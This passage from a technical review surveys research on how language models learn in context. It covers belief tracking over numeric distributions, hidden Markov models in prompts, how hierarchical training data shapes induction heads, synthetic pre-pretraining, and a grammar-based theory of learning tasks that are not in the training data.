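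Jerpelea's network learned its variable during training, but a model may also have to learn a process from its prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. A hundred numbers are too few to trace out a bell curve, so the model seems to have a prior that favours one.

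The model's activations for sequences with different means lay along a smooth curve, and those for different standard deviations lay along another. A linear classifier could identify which of nine means had been used to generate a sequence, with 87% accuracy from the first layer's activations and 99% from the last layer's. Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's estimate of the mean by moving its last-layer activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the predicted mean reached 500 but the predicted spread became far too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100. The activations therefore control the prediction, but editing the last layer cannot show how earlier layers produced the estimate.

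In another test, 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 preceded numbers with a mean of 700. An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would average all the numbers. After 300 new ones, its estimate of the mean would be

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

and its estimate of the standard deviation would be about 196. Llama moved to the new mean quickly, and its predicted spread widened before returning to about the correct value after roughly 300 numbers.

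Giving less weight to old numbers lets Llama respond faster to a change, but it would have made the estimate less accurate if the distribution had never changed. Llama behaves like an observer who expects sources to change, which is reasonable for a model trained on text. When the distribution switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted faster to later switches than to early ones, as if it had also learned from the prompt that switches were likely.

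### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn a whole HMM from one sequence. They gave Qwen and Llama models up to 2,048 tokens from each of 234 HMM settings, with 2 to 64 states, and compared the models' accuracy with that of a predictor that knows the true parameters.

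The models came close to this predictor when the HMM was not too random and its state changed quickly. In an example with eight states and eight tokens, Qwen2.5-7B learned faster and more reliably than several standard methods, including Baum–Welch, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and estimating the parameters. The number of states did not affect how quickly the models learned if the randomness stayed the same.

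The present state's effect on later states is multiplied at each step by roughly a number that Dai and colleagues call λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.5, about 3% of the effect remains after five steps, but with λ₂ = 0.99 the effect takes 69 steps to fall by half. When λ₂ was high, the language models learned more slowly and often fell short of the optimum.

This makes the success harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues showed that when the effect of the past fades quickly, a predictor that uses only the last token is close to optimal. So high accuracy on these sequences does not require a belief that summarizes a long history.

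In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the same researchers looked for the method behind the predictions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* compares 12 models with several standard methods on 75 HMMs with four states each. No method matched the models everywhere, but two kinds came close enough to remain plausible:

- Window methods learn from the prompt how the last few tokens predict the next one. In the simplest version, each of these tokens adds its own contribution to the score of every possible next token.
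- Spectral methods use the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples to build an update rule, which they then apply step by step, much as an observer updates a belief.

To choose between them, the researchers probed Qwen3-1.7B's activations, using only the directions in which the activations vary most. This restriction avoids the problem that made the ordinary probe's results misleading on Mess3. With enough directions, a linear probe recovered the true beliefs over hidden states almost perfectly from an early layer onwards.

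They then replaced activations with those from another sequence and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. In a setting where the state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, replacements worked in later layers but failed in the first three, although the beliefs were already readable there. Among the representations of specific methods, the one for a four-token window method changed the output most reliably. A representation based only on the last token had almost no effect in this setting, although a probe could read it well.

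The researchers conclude that language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference". In the slow and noisy setting, Qwen's predictions settled close to those of the window method, even though a longer memory would have lowered the loss. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the beliefs well, but replacing the whole activation vector did not make the output match what the new belief implied. This is similar to the "inert" representations of Lepori and colleagues.

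These results count against the specific claim that pretrained models handle a new HMM by learning its exact belief update. A useful approximation can work without identifying the full process, as with networks that count the transitions of an unseen Markov chain. The results do not rule out inference about the process, however, because a window method still has to learn its weights from the prompt. A fair Bayesian comparison should also start without knowing the HMM, whereas the true beliefs in these tests assume that its parameters are known.

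### Training data with and without shared structure

Prompts can show what a pretrained model does, but not what in its training data led to that behavior. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) varied the data directly. In their small experiment, each sequence has a global hidden variable and several segments, each with its own local hidden variable. The last token of a segment depends on both variables, so to predict it well, a network has to combine evidence about the global variable from earlier segments with evidence about the local variable from the current segment.

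The researchers compared this with a flat version, in which the last token depends only on the local variable. The flat version's probabilities are averages over the global variable, so short stretches look similar to those in the hierarchical data, but earlier segments don't help with prediction. Transformers trained on the hierarchical data developed much stronger induction heads. Their function vectors also improved predictions more when inserted into another input. On the flat data, both measures stayed near zero throughout training.

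Rohweder and colleagues then trained larger models on two kinds of artificial text and compared them with OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. They trained one model on text from a grammar that builds documents out of segments, sentences, subjects, verbs and objects, with a different ranking of word frequencies in each document. This model developed induction heads at about 6,000 training steps, and its function vectors improved from about the same point. Its induction heads developed much as OLMo-1B's did. They trained another model on n-gram text, in which each token depends only on the few before it. This model developed no induction heads and showed no in-context learning.

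The n-gram text was a weak comparison, however. The possible next tokens are ranked in the same order of likelihood after every history, and only the steepness of the distribution varies. The best guess is therefore always the same token, and a network gains little from using the context. Besides being nested, the grammar text also differed in that each document had its own word frequencies to infer.

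Rohweder and colleagues regard hierarchy as necessary for induction heads, but Aoyama and colleagues produced them by training on artificial text based on word pairs, as long as repeated pairs were frequent and reliable. Both results fit a broader condition, which is that earlier parts of a sequence must contain information about later parts, and the network must be unable to store that information in its weights. A global variable that differs between sequences is one way to meet this condition, which supports the account based on data from many sources.

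### Synthetic sequences before text

If training on a structured process teaches a network something general, it should also help the network learn ordinary text. Some researchers therefore train language models briefly on artificial sequences before training them on text. In earlier work, Hu and colleagues found that sequences of nested brackets helped models learn English with less data. They attributed this to grammar, reasoning that a model that has learned to nest brackets would be better prepared to nest clauses.

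Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this explanation on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They trained each model for 500 steps on artificial sequences, then for 10,000 steps on about 21 billion tokens of ordinary training data. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter models trained this way differed from models that skipped the first phase, averaged over four mixtures of training data. Negative numbers in the last column are improvements.

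| Artificial task | Average on ten benchmarks, points | Grammar test, points | Loss on recalling a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match interleaved brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Match brackets with identifying labels | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Predict a cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Remove duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. It has no grammar or nesting, but a first phase of training on its output helped about as much as one on brackets. A first phase on ordinary text raised the benchmark average by only 0.2 points, so the extra training steps do not explain the gains. Not all structured sequences help, since a first phase on the task of removing duplicates did serious damage.

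Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the three helpful tasks teach a model to retrieve information from a specific earlier position, such as the bracket that a closing bracket matches. Removing duplicates requires only a record of which tokens have appeared. Training on interleaved brackets improved list recall in all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four data mixtures, but grammar improved by more than the variation between checkpoints in only one of them.

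The benefit lasted through longer training. On one data mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model with the first phase averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while a model without it averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the gain fell to 0.6 points but remained positive throughout.

The results for the largest models cast some doubt on this explanation, however. After 21 and 42 billion tokens, their list recall was slightly worse than without the first phase, but their benchmark averages were 0.5 and 0.3 points higher. Better retrieval may therefore be only part of the reason for the improvement. The experiment also provides little evidence about few-shot learning, because seven of the ten benchmarks use no worked examples. Few-shot learning requires more than good retrieval, and the HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks with much less copying.

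Training on data from one process can help a network with data from another, even if the network doesn't carry over a model of the first process. Bracket grammars and automata don't produce English, but a network trained on their output seems to learn a way of using context that transfers to English.

### Tasks outside the list

An obvious objection to the theory of Riechers and colleagues is that it doesn't cover the most remarkable cases, in which a model carries out a task that appears in no training document. The objection is especially serious for accounts in which a model chooses from a fixed list of sources. Bayes' rule multiplies each source's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a source with a prior probability of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

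Michael Hahn and Navin Goyal address this in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* by replacing the list with a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of tasks. They make four main assumptions:

1. A tree of operations generates each document. An operation can pass objects to its parts, so that the name of a country and the name of its capital refer to the same country.
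2. The grammar can apply one operation to many objects, as in a list of countries with their capitals.
3. No operation is too rare. A tree with D operations therefore has a probability of at least e^(−ρD), where ρ is a constant.
4. The predictor has learned the exact distribution of documents.

Under these assumptions, the total number of errors on prompts with increasing numbers of examples, up to n, is on average at most

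constant × (Rₙ + D)

Here D is the number of operations needed to describe the task, and Rₙ measures how much longer the description becomes when the operation applies to n objects instead of one. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the average error rate approaches zero as the prompt gets longer. The constant depends on the grammar but not on the task or the number of examples.

A simplified case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the grammar produces the right task with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the inputs in the prompt give no evidence about the task. The predictor averages over all tasks, so it gives the full list of correct answers a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. Its total loss on the answers is therefore at most 20 bits. Whenever its top answer is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the loss. So the predictor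 can make at most 20 errors, however many examples the prompt contains.

The same reasoning limits the number of errors to log₂ N for a list of N equally likely tasks, but it gives no limit for a task that is not on the list. With a grammar that combines simpler tasks, a new combination can still be learned, but it takes longer. For example, if "capital of" and "first letter of" each have a probability of about one in a thousand, "first letter of the capital" has a probability of about one in a million, so the limit rises from about 10 errors to about 20.

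The result depends heavily on the second assumption. An ordinary context-free grammar can produce a list of pairs, but it expands each pair independently, so it can't require the same relation to hold in every pair. For such grammars, Rₙ is infinite with more than one example. Hahn and Goyal argue that natural language can express this kind of repetition, for instance in lists and in sentences that leave out a repeated verb.

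### Recombining what was learned

Since real networks do not learn the exact distribution, Hahn and Goyal also trained transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters. Their artificial world has 30 objects and ten functions, each of which assigns an object to every object. They generated 500 million tokens with each of four methods, then tested the networks on prompts with up to 14 examples:

| Training documents | Few-shot results of the largest network |
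|---|---|
| Lists of objects and their values under one function | Solved only tasks with a single function |
| Sequences from five HMMs | Solved none of the tasks |
| Sequences from a new HMM for each document | Above chance on some tasks that combine functions |
| Short random programs that combine functions, with loops | Nearly perfect on simple tasks and above chance on every group of tasks |

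In-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed either loops from the programs or the instruction that introduces an object related to an earlier one. Removing if-then instructions had no clear effect. Tasks with longer descriptions needed more examples, as the bound predicts. The networks did not depend on having seen the test format, because the pattern of results stayed much the same when the researchers removed every document that contained a possible test prompt (fewer than 0.02% of all documents).

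Two particular functions never appeared in the same training program. In most tasks where the answer depends on relations between given objects, replacing the usual functions with these two made little difference. But no network could apply one to the result of the other in a single step. When the examples in the prompt also showed the intermediate result before the answer, even the smallest network succeeded. Each step then involved only one function, which the network had already learned.

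This is the best evidence for the reply that new tasks recombine learned parts. It goes beyond the theorem, because the training programs could never have produced a task with both functions. The theorem covers tasks that are absent from a finite training set but have some probability under the grammar, so it extends the in-distribution account to rare combinations.

The failure on direct composition shows that networks cannot always combine operations they have learned. Networks can also handle new sources without building them from familiar operations. Those trained on many regression tasks or Markov chains learned general estimation methods, and the in-context algebra model used rules that all groups share.

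Pretrained models fit the theory in some respects. Hahn and Goyal gave text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, artificial tasks such as reversing or shifting strings of letters. The model needed more examples when the rule was more complex, and it did better at composing two operations when the prompt included the intermediate result. However, nobody knows the grammar behind natural text, so researchers cannot calculate D for a real task in advance and could easily call a task simple just because a model has learned it.

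### Learning a new grammar from the prompt

Formal languages provide a stricter test, because an experimenter can invent a grammar the model has almost certainly never seen. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models strings from such grammars, either as examples in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They tested whether a model gave new strings from the language a higher probability than strings with a single mistake. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

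After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), all models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in most models, even with the same number of examples. A few models did nearly as well with prompting as their fine-tuned versions, so models can infer much of a new grammar from a prompt. Most, however, left much of the available information unused.

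Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. The two methods did about equally well only on the language closest to the original. The researchers call this a test of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning that the test strings differ from the examples. It does not measure distance from the text the models were first trained on, since that text included none of these languages.

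Poor results on the more distant languages are also weak evidence against either method, because even a learner that had inferred the original grammar perfectly could not predict which rules the experimenter would change. If the reply about recombination is right, we should expect success only when the prompt or earlier training supplies the parts of the new task.

How well the models learned a language from the prompt depended on which tokens it used, even when the grammar stayed the same. They were tested with digits, Latin letters and tokens that rarely occur in training text, and did worst with the rare ones. Fine-tuning was affected much less. The models' ability to learn a new process from a prompt therefore depends on how familiar they are with the tokens that express it, whereas an observer who inferred only the abstract grammar would do equally well with any set of symbols.
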